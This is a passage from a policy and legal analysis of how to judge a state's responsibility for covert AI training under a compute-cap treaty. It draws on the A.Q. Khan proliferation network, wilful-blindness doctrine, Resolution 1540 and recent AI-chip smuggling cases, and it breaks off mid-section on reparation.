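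An early breach is useful only if other governments act on it in time. In *Pulp Mills*, the mill was already running when the judges ruled. They declared that Uruguay had acted wrongly but let the mill stay open. The draft treaty is much faster on paper. A member that raises a concern must receive an acknowledgement within 36 hours and a clarification within five days. If another state questioned C on day 30, C could no longer say that nobody had told it, and its answer would be due on day 35, with about three-quarters of the computation still to do.

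## Testing a government's claim that it did not know: Pakistan and A.Q. Khan

State C might reply on day 35 that it knew nothing and that one dishonest businessman had deceived everyone. Pakistan's government gave a similar answer in 2004, after A.Q. Khan, who had run its uranium enrichment laboratory, turned out to have sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Later evidence suggests that whether "the government" knew depends on the customer, the year and the official.

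### What Khan built and what he sold

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s on technology for Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the type that can sustain a chain reaction. A centrifuge raises that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and a plant with thousands of centrifuges can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

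After India's nuclear test in 1974, Khan offered Pakistan his services and took centrifuge drawings home. He soon ran the state's enrichment plant, later named Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), which bought much of its equipment through a covert network of European suppliers. General Pervez Musharraf, who seized power in 1999, writes in his memoir *In the Line of Fire* (2006) that the government gave Khan money without audits and left security to him. Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Khan became a national hero.

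By then his network was also selling. In *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (2007), Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited the 2007 study *Nuclear Black Markets* for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, counts at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that did deals with Khan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, investigated the network's sales to Libya. Its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) lists 13 countries, including Malaysia, Switzerland and South Africa, where people or companies made or shipped the equipment.

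| Customer | What the network supplied |
|---|---|
| Iran | Drawings and parts of two dismantled centrifuges in 1987, by Iran's account; parts for about 500 more in the mid-1990s |
| North Korea | Nearly two dozen centrifuges, training and visits to secret plants, by Musharraf's account |
| Libya | 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997; two advanced machines in 2000; many parts for an order of 10,000 more; documents on how to build a nuclear weapon |

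By common estimates, 10,000 of the advanced machines could enrich enough uranium for about ten bombs a year. Libya never received the rotating parts, so it could not have run the machines.

Khan's deputy managed much of this business from Dubai. In *Remarks at the National Defense University*, US President Bush (2004) described how the deputy used a computer company as a front, laundered the money and ordered parts from a factory in Malaysia. American and British intelligence officers followed one shipment from Malaysia to Dubai and then onto the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. German and Italian authorities stopped the ship in October 2003. They found centrifuge parts that the ship's manifest listed as used machine parts. Libya was already discussing its weapons programmes with Britain and the United States, and it renounced them that December.

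In terms of the hypothetical training run, Pakistan was the home state. Dubai housed the middleman, and Malaysia hosted the factory.

### The government's account

Musharraf recounts that in September 2003 the CIA's director, George Tenet, showed him drawings of a Pakistani centrifuge, with part numbers and signatures. Pakistani investigators began work in November. They intercepted a letter in which Khan advised contacts in Iran to give the IAEA only the names of dead people, as he was doing in Pakistan.

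Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004. He spoke in English, which suggests the government wanted foreigners to hear him. According to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, he said there was "never ever any kind of authorization" from the government and that his subordinates had followed his instructions. Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest.

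In his memoir, Musharraf denies that the army or any past government was "ever involved or had any knowledge". He says Khan did it all for money, with four to six helpers at KRL, most of whom didn't understand what they were part of.

Two days before Khan's confession, a Pakistani official told reporters that investigators blamed a lapse in security, according to RFE/RL (2004). That explanation helps a government accused of ordering the sales, but it would come close to admitting a breach if the government had a treaty duty to prevent them.

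### Why the confession proves little

Khan changed his story several times. *End of AQ network* (Tahir, 2009), a blog post that appears to reproduce a chapter of the IISS study, is the most detailed account of the Pakistani inquiry. According to this account, Khan first denied helping Iran, then said that two aides of former prime minister Benazir Bhutto, both dead by then, had persuaded him to do it. The Congressional Research Service (2004) noted press reports that he had told investigators that a former army chief, Mirza Aslam Beg, knew about the transfers to Iran, and that Musharraf knew about those to North Korea. Khan took all the blame himself when he spoke on television.

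Khan withdrew his confession in July 2008. *Qadeer links Musharraf to nuke delivery* (Ahmad, 2008) reports his new claim that Pakistani security officials had supervised the loading of centrifuges onto a North Korean plane in 2000. According to Fox News (2015), Khan also said that he had taken sole responsibility because people persuaded him it was in the national interest, and that they had broken a promise to free him.

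Khan had a motive each time. In 2004 he needed a pardon, and by 2008 he had spent four years confined to his house on the orders of Musharraf, whom he was accusing. Musharraf was not neutral either, because he had led the army since October 1998 and an inquiry that implicated the army in later sales would have implicated him. Pakistani investigators questioned Beg and another former army chief, Jehangir Karamat. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistan and its proliferator* reported that, according to Musharraf, they found no evidence against either man.

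Outsiders could have tested these claims, but Musharraf refused to give the inquiry's results to any international agency or to hand Khan over to another country, according to VOA's *Musharraf Pardons Nuclear Scientist* (2004). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quotes him asking journalists whether, even if one accepted for the sake of argument that the army was involved, it would serve the national interest to shout about it from the rooftops. The remark wasn't an admission, but it suggests that he would have denied army involvement whether or not it was true, so his denial is weak evidence.

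Pakistan let the IAEA and several governments submit written questions for Khan, and it passed back his answers. By 2006 it had stopped, saying his interrogation was complete. In 2007, other members of the network told the IAEA about previously undisclosed dealings with Libya. Libya then acknowledged that Khan had offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984, three years before Musharraf says Khan's activities began. Musharraf may not have known. Either Khan hid the meeting from his interrogators or Pakistan kept it from the IAEA. Outsiders had no good way to tell which, because they had never questioned Khan in person, and he died in 2021.

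Physical evidence was more useful. Inspectors had found traces of enriched uranium in Iran and Libya, and both countries said the traces had arrived on imported equipment. In May 2005 Pakistan sent centrifuge parts to the IAEA for testing. The results largely supported Iran and Libya's explanation.

### Missiles and aircraft

Suspicion that the Pakistani state itself directed a sale is strongest for North Korea. In April 1998 KRL tested the Ghauri, a missile derived from a North Korean design. Musharraf acknowledges a deal between the two governments but insists that Pakistan paid cash and gave no nuclear technology in return. Many outsiders suspected that Pakistan had traded nuclear technology for missiles, because it was short of foreign currency and KRL worked on both missiles and centrifuges.

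A swap of centrifuges for missiles would point to state direction, since the officials who agreed to buy the missiles would have had to decide how to pay for them. Bank records could help show whether there was a swap, but Musharraf's memoir gives neither the price nor the payment dates. The missile deal proves official dealings with North Korea and gives Pakistan a possible motive for supplying centrifuges, but it doesn't prove that the state used them as payment.

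Khan later gave journalists a letter, dated 1998 and apparently from a North Korean official, describing a $3 million payment to Karamat. *The Washington Post* published it in 2011, and Karamat strongly denied the allegation. If genuine, the letter would be strong evidence that a top official knew, though it would fit private corruption better than national policy. Anything supplied by Khan needs independent support. London Review of Books' *Pakistan's Nuclear Bomb* considers the evidence of military involvement compelling for Iran and North Korea but less clear for Libya.

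Pakistan's military flights to North Korea show that the state had the means to deliver centrifuges, but not that it did so. In the summer of 2002, Pakistani military C-130s flew to Pyongyang. Army officials said the planes were collecting shoulder-fired missiles that Pakistan had bought for $500 million. The state certainly directed the flights, because military transport planes fly on orders, but nobody has publicly shown that they carried nuclear equipment. Khan had also left KRL by then.

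In 2000, Pakistani agents searched a chartered plane bound for North Korea and found nothing. Musharraf writes that someone had warned Khan's people, who then left the suspicious cargo behind. According to Tahir's text, American intelligence prompted the search. If someone did warn Khan's people, it was probably a person with inside knowledge of the search, which suggests that at least one official was helping Khan. The search is also some evidence against state direction, because a government running the sale would have had no need to search the plane, except perhaps to satisfy the Americans.

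### Guards and sales brochures

Complete centrifuges left a guarded laboratory, and it is hard to see how the guards could have missed them. Pakistani investigators detained KRL's former head of security, a brigadier, and its security director, a retired brigadier. No prosecution is known to have followed, and detention alone proves nothing. Still, someone in charge of security probably knew that equipment was leaving.

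That person may not have known that the shipments were unauthorised. Khan, the laboratory's director, was in charge of his own security, so he could have reassured a guard who asked questions. The main military intelligence agency, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), had orders to protect the programme from foreign spies, not to investigate Khan's sales. By Musharraf's own account, then, the government was negligent, even if every minister was honest, because it let the person best placed to steal from the programme supervise its guards.

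KRL also printed brochures advertising equipment used in centrifuge plants, and its staff handed them out at an arms fair in Karachi in November 2000. In July of that year, Pakistan's commerce ministry had published a newspaper notice explaining how to apply for permission to export nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges.

Officials could therefore hardly claim not to know that KRL wanted foreign customers. The advertising supports a finding of constructive knowledge, and the ministry's notice suggests that some officials were willing to permit nuclear exports. Neither shows that anyone approved the secret sales to Iran, Libya or North Korea, because a laboratory can openly look for customers who could get a licence while its director secretly supplies customers who could not.

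### Fourteen years of warnings

The history posted by Tahir contains a series of warnings that reached senior officials. Musharraf confirms some of the later ones.

| Year | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | The ISI's chief told the president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, that A.Q. Khan was meeting "suspicious characters" in Dubai | The president told the scientist to be careful and to stay clear of the ISI |
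| 1996 | Pakistan's atomic energy commission, KRL's rival, had complained repeatedly | The army chief ordered an audit, which political leaders soon dropped |
| 1998 | The United States pressed for an investigation | The ISI compiled hundreds of pages on Khan's wealth, but the government did nothing significant about his sales |
| 1999 | A report said that North Korean nuclear experts were visiting KRL disguised as missile engineers | Musharraf and other officers questioned Khan, who denied it |
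| 2000 | Investigators found $8 million in bank accounts and a $10 million hotel in Timbuktu | No charges |
| 2000 | Khan sought clearance for a cargo flight with stops in Iran in both directions | Musharraf banned the stops |

When the president warned the suspect in 1989, he may have approved of the sales, or he may have wanted to protect the smuggling on which Pakistan's own bomb depended. In either case, the head of state knew of the suspicion.

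The financial inquiries point more to negligence than to knowledge. A rich official with foreign bank accounts might be taking bribes from suppliers rather than selling nuclear technology. Still, officials should have asked where the money came from. According to The Washington Times (2004), Musharraf told an interviewer that there had been good reason not to investigate Khan's wealth before the 1998 nuclear tests, so the failure to ask was at least partly deliberate.

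The 1999 report was different because it specifically concerned centrifuge secrets. From then on, Musharraf knew of the risk, even if he lacked proof. He writes that he later became "reasonably convinced that A.Q. was up to mischief", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody in authority knew anything.

Musharraf eventually took control of the laboratories' finances and security away from their directors in 2000, and he retired Khan in March 2001. But he also made Khan an adviser with a minister's rank, and Khan continued his business through Dubai. Parts for Libya's biggest order started arriving in large quantities in December 2002, more than three years after the report about the North Korean visitors.

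### How much of the denial survives

Hassan Abbas, an academic who has studied the network, argues in Quartz's *For Islam and against America* that Khan's dealings with Iran, North Korea and Libya need separate explanations because the people and motives differed. Fitzpatrick similarly places Pakistan's complicity on a spectrum, from Khan's purchases for Pakistan's own bomb, which the state authorised and paid for, to the sales to Libya, which were almost entirely private business.

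The claim that Khan acted alone is most believable for Libya, where foreign workshops made most of the later parts. It is least believable for North Korea, because the two governments already had a missile deal and North Korean engineers were visiting KRL. Iran falls in between, because it seems likely that some officials knew, but the main evidence that army chiefs approved comes from Khan and from second-hand reports. The IISS account reaches a similar view overall. It rejects both the story that Khan was a lone rogue and the theory that he was merely a front for the state, and concludes that he made most of his deals on his own initiative.

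### Why no state was held responsible

An accuser might have been able to attribute some of the sales to Pakistan, because Khan ran a state laboratory and a state is responsible for its officials' conduct even when they exceed their orders. In the *Caire* case of 1929, a claims commission held Mexico responsible after army officers killed a Frenchman who had refused to give them money. The officers wanted the money for themselves, but they had used their military position against him.

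By that reasoning, centrifuges that Khan took from KRL could count as Pakistan's exports even if he kept the proceeds. The argument is weaker for parts that a Malaysian factory made after he left KRL.

Proving that Pakistan had broken an obligation was the harder part. It had never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it hadn't promised to withhold this technology. In the Libyan deal, the buyer committed the clearest treaty violation. Libya had joined the treaty, and the IAEA found that it had failed to report nuclear imports and activities.

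Pakistan's national law also had a gap. According to Tahir's text, the government found no export-control law it could use to charge Khan, and it feared that a trial would expose state secrets. Some host states had similar gaps. Malaysian police concluded that Khan's deputy had not broken Malaysian law, so the government held him under a security act.

The United States also needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Rediff's *US supports A Q Khan pardon* (2004) reported that the State Department called the pardon an internal matter. According to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*, the White House didn't publicly ask how far Pakistan's government or army had been involved. Washington also held back because it wanted Khan's information to shut down the rest of the network. It had sanctioned KRL in 2003 but not Pakistan as a whole. In 2006, because of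 the earlier sales, it refused Pakistan a civil nuclear agreement like the one it was giving India, though no court had found Pakistan responsible.

No court was likely to test Pakistan's claim that it did not know. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved accept its jurisdiction, and no government brought a case. The IAEA had no right to inspect Khan Research Laboratories. The UN Security Council could have singled out Pakistan, but it adopted a rule for all states instead.

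### What Resolution 1540 requires

On 28 April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. Bush had proposed such a resolution in the autumn of 2003 and used the Khan case to press for it. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every UN member, including states outside the relevant treaties. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted in favour and passed an export-control law later that year.

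The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them, such as missiles. States must not support private parties that try to obtain them. States must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts, secure sensitive materials, police their borders, and control exports and goods in transit. A committee of the Council collects states' reports on their compliance, and its current mandate runs until November 2032.

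The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Khan would fit this definition if his confession was true, even though he ran a state laboratory. A government that said today that a weapons scientist had acted without authority would be describing someone the resolution requires it to control. The resolution doesn't apply to sales made before its adoption.

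Enforcement has been the resolution's weak point. In *Nuclear Black Markets*, testimony to the US Congress, Fitzpatrick (2007) praised the resolution for making states responsible for what leaves their borders, but called the follow-through feeble "to the point of negligence" and saw the lack of any verification as a major defect. The resolution requires states to have "appropriate effective" controls without defining them, and the committee relies heavily on governments' own reports.

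Resolution 1540 doesn't cover AI training. A similar resolution could extend a compute cap to states that refused to join the treaty, unless one of the Security Council's five permanent members vetoed it.

### Judging the same claim about a training run

A government that had joined an agreement to cap compute couldn't rely on Pakistan's best legal defence, because it would have promised to prevent the training run. But it would be harder to attribute the run to the government. Khan was a public official using state equipment, so even a secret sale by him might count as Pakistan's act without any order from above, whereas the AI firm's managers are private citizens.

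Investigators would also have much less history to work with. Khan's sales lasted over 15 years, long enough for repeated warnings to reach the government. A 146-day training run might produce one warning or none. Investigators should therefore look at what officials did with earlier tips about the same firm, and whether they treated other firms the same way. They should also establish which office received each tip, because Switzerland's intelligence service kept what it knew about Crypto AG from the police and ministers.

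Seizing equipment would achieve less against covert AI training than it did against the Khan network. The authorities kept essential machinery out of Libya by stopping the *BBC China*, but a firm could transmit a finished AI model abroad before anyone reached the data centre. The Khan network was already moving towards electronic transfer. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including information on weapon design, was in electronic form.

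The IAEA's reports on Libya also suggest a careful way to judge a claim of ignorance. When the agency has enough evidence to confirm a state's account, it calls the account "consistent" with its findings. When it has too little evidence to confirm the account but no credible evidence against it, it says "not inconsistent". If C's files are thin but nothing contradicts them, its claim merits only "not inconsistent". Pakistan's denial that it knew of the later sales to Libya might merit that description too, but Musharraf's broader claim that no government had any knowledge would not, because his memoir contradicts it.

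## Telling weak oversight from oversight kept weak on purpose

C may have kept few records because it lacked the staff, or because someone in its government wanted it that way. C may have failed in its duty of due diligence in either case, since that duty doesn't depend on motive. Even deliberate neglect wouldn't make the training run C's own act, because tolerating a firm's conduct is not the same as directing it. Other governments will still want to know the motive, because they might respond to a staff shortage with money and training, but to deliberate neglect with penalties.

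### How a government avoids finding out

The simplest way for C to avoid learning about a firm's covert training is not to require data centres to report their customers, so that no official receives a document naming the firm. C can also employ so few inspectors that they never visit most sites. It can split the evidence among agencies, so that customs knows about the chips, the energy regulator knows about the power and the tax office knows who pays the rent, but nobody is allowed to combine their records. If a tip arrives anyway, C can leave it with an office that has no power to enter buildings.

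All of these have innocent explanations. Data centres are a new industry in many countries, privacy laws often stop agencies from sharing files, and most regulators are short of staff. Investigators usually learn more from how the system was designed, including who proposed a register of customers, who rejected it and why. The Swiss intelligence director's refusal to take a written note about Crypto AG in 2017 is clearer evidence of avoidance than a department's lack of staff.

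A government can also choose to know less without meaning to protect anyone. In 2025, for example, the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners, and said openly that it was doing so to spare small businesses the paperwork.

### Wilful blindness

In criminal law, a person is wilfully blind if they deliberately avoid confirming a fact they have reason to suspect. The leading American definition comes from a patent dispute over deep fryers. A Hong Kong company copied a fryer made by the French firm SEB, then hired a lawyer to check for American patents without telling him about the copying. It later argued that it hadn't known about SEB's patent.

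In *Global-Tech Appliances* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court borrowed the criminal doctrine of willful blindness and ruled against the company by eight votes to one. Under the Court's test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Negligence and recklessness are not enough. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference to a known risk", which the Supreme Court found too weak (Arner, 2011).

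C's energy minister would meet both requirements if he read a memo saying that a building probably housed an undeclared cluster, and then cancelled the inspection so that nobody could confirm it. He would not meet them if he had only failed to set up an inspectorate. The test is hard to apply to a whole government, because one official may suspect there is a cluster while another cancels the inspection to save money.

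International law has no settled doctrine of wilful blindness for states. It hardly needs one for duties of prevention, where constructive knowledge is enough, because it is easier to prove that C should have known than that someone in C suspected the truth and avoided it. The doctrine would matter more where a rule requires actual knowledge, as Article 16 does when one state helps another to break the law. Harriet Moynihan, a lawyer at the London think tank Chatham House, argued in 2016 that wilful blindness should count as knowledge under that article. The statute of the International Criminal Court has a similar rule for individuals, under which a civilian superior can be guilty of subordinates' crimes after consciously disregarding information that clearly indicated them.

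### Rebels in eastern Congo

The International Court of Justice had to distinguish inability from toleration in a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Uganda in 1999, after Ugandan troops invaded. Uganda counter-claimed that Congo, known as Zaire until May 1997, had for years let rebels attack Uganda from Congolese territory.

In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the judges agreed that a state must not tolerate armed groups that operate against another state. But they found that both anti-Ugandan and anti-Zairean rebels had been active in the border region, which is mountainous and far from Zaire's capital, and that neither government had been able to stop them. They therefore refused to treat Zaire's inaction as toleration.

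Three of the 17 judges voted to uphold at least part of the counter-claim. One of them, Pieter Kooijmans, thought that a state with a duty of vigilance should have to show what it had tried and what difficulties it had met. His approach seems better for a compute cap, because the state holds the records of its own efforts.

The court was stricter with Uganda in Ituri, a district of north-eastern Congo that Ugandan troops controlled. It found that Uganda was the occupying power there and responsible for any lack of vigilance in preventing abuses by others, including rebels acting on their own. Elsewhere in Congo, Uganda supported rebel groups but did not control them, and the court found no breach of a duty of vigilance over their looting of natural resources.

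The difference affected compensation. According to a commentary that shares the judgment's title, *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, the court could not base any award in 2022 for rebel damage outside Ituri on Uganda's lack of vigilance. Congo could recover only where it proved a close enough causal link between the damage and Uganda's support for a rebel group. In Ituri, the court reversed the burden of proof, so Uganda had to show that its failures as occupier had not caused a particular injury.

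State C will find it hard to compare itself with Zaire. A data centre stands beside a road and a power line, usually in a region that the government firmly controls, and police could reach it within an hour. C might lack people who understand what is inside, but that is a much narrower excuse, and C can fix the shortage by hiring or borrowing specialists.

### Measuring oversight

| What to compare | Points to incapacity | Points to choice |
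|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and budget against the size of the industry | The industry grew faster than the government could hire | The industry pays large sums in tax, but ministers refuse to fund inspectors |
| Spending on similar risks | Banks and chemical plants also go uninspected | Only data centres escape inspection |
| Action after a warning | Officials send the few people they have, or ask for help | Nobody visits the site, or somebody warns the firm |

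How a state responds to a warning is usually the best evidence of whether its oversight is weak or kept weak on purpose, because following up takes the least effort. A state may lack the staff to check every data centre, but two people with a car can check one address. Even wealthy states can fail to follow up, as Germany's regulator did with published warnings about Volkswagen.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body, grades each country twice so that governments cannot use good laws to conceal poor results. Its assessors first rate how well the country's laws and powers comply with 40 recommendations, from "non-compliant" to "compliant". They then rate how well the system achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as successful prosecutions, from "low" to "high". For the second grade, they visit the country, examine cases and statistics, and consider its particular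 risks. The two grades can differ widely, as they did for laws on company ownership. The reports that states file under Resolution 1540 are less revealing because governments mostly describe their own controls.

A gap between the two grades doesn't show intent, since a country may have passed its law only last year. If the gap remains after five years and several warnings, the government has more to explain.

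### How Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand responded

No compute cap binds these three countries, but their conduct over American export controls shows what the method can reveal about a host state.

Singapore has published the fullest account. In *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), its Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore does not enforce other states' unilateral export controls but does act against companies that break Singaporean law. Police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025, without a request from another country. Singapore learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025, when US officials came to inspect the company. The US Commerce Department had opened its own investigation in 2024.

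The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, so the police needed records from abroad to find out where they ended up. In July 2025 the police asked US authorities to get the American supplier, Super Micro, to cooperate. The ministry says the police repeated the request several times and received little help. If so, part of the evidence Singapore needed was in the United States, which is now complaining about diversion.

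By July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud over server purchases. On 13 November it charged a fifth person and two more companies with money laundering, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual And Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026). The police treated Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, more leniently. In February 2026 they concluded that they couldn't prove she was involved in false declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering the country.

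A critic could call that lenient, and the ministry has an obvious interest in presenting its work well. But the government opened the investigation unprompted and kept asking Washington for evidence, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to stay ignorant.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or trans-ship advanced American AI chips. In a trade agreement signed with the United States that October, it also agreed to align with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. Enforcement has been weaker than these commitments. On 13 November 2026, the trade ministry said it was checking whether companies linked to the Megaspeed affair had re-exported chips lawfully (Malaysiakini, *Miti*, 2026). Six days later, a deputy minister promised a review of chip shipments with customs and other agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI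 chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the country lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. He asked how Washington could expect enforcement from a government that couldn't name the importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia had proposed that the United States supply a list of importers.

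The minister's remark is candid but a weak excuse. Journalists had already used Malaysian customs data to count Megaspeed's imports, so the government could have made at least a partial list itself. Customs forms may not specify the chips inside a server or the customer who will use them, but the government could make each operator declare its chips and tenants as a condition of approval. It already approves projects on a large scale. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that data centres have brought the country nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021.

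None of this shows that Malaysia wanted chips to disappear. The industry grew very quickly, and Malaysia asked for the list, as a government that wanted to know would. What Malaysia does over the next few months will be better evidence, especially what it does with the names if it gets them.

Much less is public about Thailand. The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's unnamed sources linked the Super Micro case to OBON Corp., a Bangkok company that is a public partner of Thailand's national AI strategy. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports that a Thai government spokesperson declined to comment. That silence is compatible with a confidential investigation, embarrassment or inaction. OBON's official role gives the government a possible motive to ignore any smuggling,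 but it is not evidence that anyone did.

### The American agency's own budget

By the first measure in the table, the United States also does badly. CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had an enforcement budget of $55 million a year. That budget had shrunk in real terms even as BIS took on the new chip controls and sanctions on Russia. In 2023, BIS had one export control officer for South-east Asia and Australia.

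| Budget year | BIS's total budget | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $191 million | In force when CNAS wrote |
| 2026 | $313 million | White House request |
| 2026 | About $235 million | Approved by Congress |
| 2027 | $414.2 million | Senate bill |

The last figure comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* and could change before it becomes law. If enforcement kept the share it has in CNAS's figures, about 29%, it would get roughly $119 million of the Senate's amount, which is more than twice the old budget but less than the estimated profits from the three cases.

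No one could reasonably conclude that the US government wanted the smuggling to succeed, because it wrote the controls, pressed other countries to respect them and prosecuted people who broke them. The White House also asked for more money than Congress provided. Agencies often stay small because legislators have other priorities or because budgets take years to adjust to a new task.

A specific decision is better evidence of intent than a low total. When BIS suspended its affiliates rule in November 2025, it knowingly gave up a tool against evasion in return for a trade truce, and it made that decision publicly and gave its reason. An investigator looking at C should search for similar decisions, including any that C made in private.

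### State C in numbers

Suppose C has 120 large data centres, including the one with the hidden cluster, and four inspectors who work in pairs. A full inspection takes a pair four weeks. Each pair can do 12 in a working year, so C inspects 24 sites a year and reaches each one about every five years. The run lasts 146 days, or 0.4 of a year. If C picks sites at random,

chance of a visit during the run = 24 × 0.4 / 120 = 8%

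Suppose also that an inspection has a 70% chance of exposing the run, and that an inspector costs $100,000 a year.

| Inspectors | Inspections a year | Chance of a visit during the run | Chance of detection | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 8% | about 6% | $400,000 |
| 20 | 120 | 40% | 28% | $2 million |

C would probably have missed the run even with 20 inspectors, so its failure to catch it with four is little evidence about its motives.

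The size of the inspectorate is somewhat more informative. If data centres pay C $200 million a year in tax, 16 more inspectors would cost 0.8% of that. Suppose C also has one inspector for every five chemical plants (60 for 300 plants), but only one for every 30 data centres. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as a fatal explosion decades ago that led C to hire the chemical inspectors, but C can't say that it is too poor to inspect anything.

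Now suppose that on day 30 another government tells C that undeclared chips are in one of 15 data centres near a named port. Two inspectors can do a quick check of a site in one day by counting the servers and comparing them with the register. C's two pairs could visit all 15 in eight working days and finish by about day 42, with roughly 70% of the computation still to do. The operator might fool them, but C would have made a real effort. If C sent nobody before the run ended on day 146, its shortage of inspectors would not explain why.

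### Should repeated warnings create a presumption?

Some would go further and, once C has ignored several warnings, presume that it meant to protect the firm. C controls the files that could prove its intent. Without this presumption, C benefits from keeping no records, and an accuser may never be able to show more than a series of unanswered letters.

Those letters are stronger evidence if an honest government would rarely ignore them. Suppose observers initially put the chance that C is protecting the firm at 10%, and that a government doing so would ignore any given warning 80% of the time.

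| Warnings ignored | Suspicion if honest governments ignore 30% | Suspicion if honest governments ignore 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 13% |
| 2 | 44% | 16% |
| 3 | 68% | 21% |

The percentages are invented, but they show that the same three warning letters can be fairly strong evidence against a well-staffed government and weak evidence against an overwhelmed one. The calculation also treats the letters as independent. If all three went to the same understaffed office, the second and third add less evidence than the table suggests.

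A presumption of knowledge is much easier to defend than a presumption of intent. In *Corfu Channel*, the court refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines just because it controlled the coast. But a government that has received a specific warning knows about the allegation, so it is reasonable to expect C to explain what it did next. To infer that C wanted the run to continue, an accuser should also have to show that C could have responded, as it could in the example with 15 sites.

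A warning should count only if it gives C something to check, such as an address, a company or a shipment. Otherwise, a rival could send C fifty vague accusations and complain that C had ignored most of them. A warning should count for less if the accuser holds back evidence that C has asked for, as Singapore says the United States did.

### Would poorer states pay for being poor?

The main objection is that rich countries will always look more diligent because they can afford more inspectors. Accusations also do damage before anyone proves intent. A 2021 International Monetary Fund study estimated that a country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF put it on its "grey list" of countries with weak controls. The FATF has since changed its criteria so that it normally doesn't put the least developed countries through this kind of review unless they pose a significant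 risk. The EU also considers what a developing country can realistically do before issuing it a fishing card.

A blanket exemption for poor countries would attract firms to them, as the sea tribunal feared with seabed mining. It would be fairer to base the expected effort on the size of a country's data-centre industry than on its national income. A poor country with no large data centres would need almost no inspectors, while one with 120 could charge the operators for inspections. Spread over 120 sites, the $2 million for 20 inspectors comes to about $17,000 a site each year, compared with $60 million for the 2,000 chips in the hidden cluster.

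Even a country with money needs time to find people who can read a training log, and a small one may struggle to keep them when the data centres pay better. It could borrow inspectors from the treaty's technical body. If C turned down free inspectors, it could no longer blame poverty, although it might legitimately fear industrial espionage. In that case, it could ask for inspectors from countries whose firms don't compete with its own.

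## Acting on a finding of responsibility

Borrowed inspectors might help C detect the next hidden training run, but the other members still have to respond to this one. The demands they can make of a state depend on what the investigation concludes about that state.

| Finding | What the state owes | What other members may do |
|---|---|---|
| The run was the state's own act | Stop it, rule out a repeat and repair the damage the run caused | Demand all of this, if necessary with countermeasures |
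| The state failed to prevent it | Stop it, correct the failure and repair the damage the failure caused | The same, in proportion to the failure |
| The state did all it reasonably could | No reparation, but it must halt and report the run once it finds out | Ask for its help and act against the firm |

The last row assumes that the treaty requires adequate efforts. If the treaty requires results, a diligent state that the firm deceived belongs in the second row.

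### Stopping the violation

The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001) contain the tests of attribution and also set out what a responsible state owes. Under Article 30, the state must end a continuing violation and, where circumstances require, offer assurances and guarantees that it won't happen again. Article 31 requires full reparation for any injury. A state can't use its own law as an excuse, so C would have to stop the run even if no statute allowed its officials to shut down a data centre.

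The International Court of Justice confirmed in its 2025 climate opinion that a state's duty to stop a wrongful act doesn't depend on whether the act caused harm.

If C cuts the power on day 40, the firm will already have used about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as DeepSeek-V3 needed, and will hold a checkpoint from which it could resume elsewhere. C therefore has to secure the checkpoint as well as the chips. If C acts only after day 146, the training is over, but C can still end two violations, the undeclared cluster and the inaccurate register. A law requiring data centres to identify their customers could serve as a guarantee against repetition.

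### Deleting the model or surrendering the chips

Reparation can take three forms. Restitution restores the earlier situation, compensation pays for damage that restitution can't undo, and satisfaction is an acknowledgement such as a formal apology. A state doesn't owe restitution if it is impossible or if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit.

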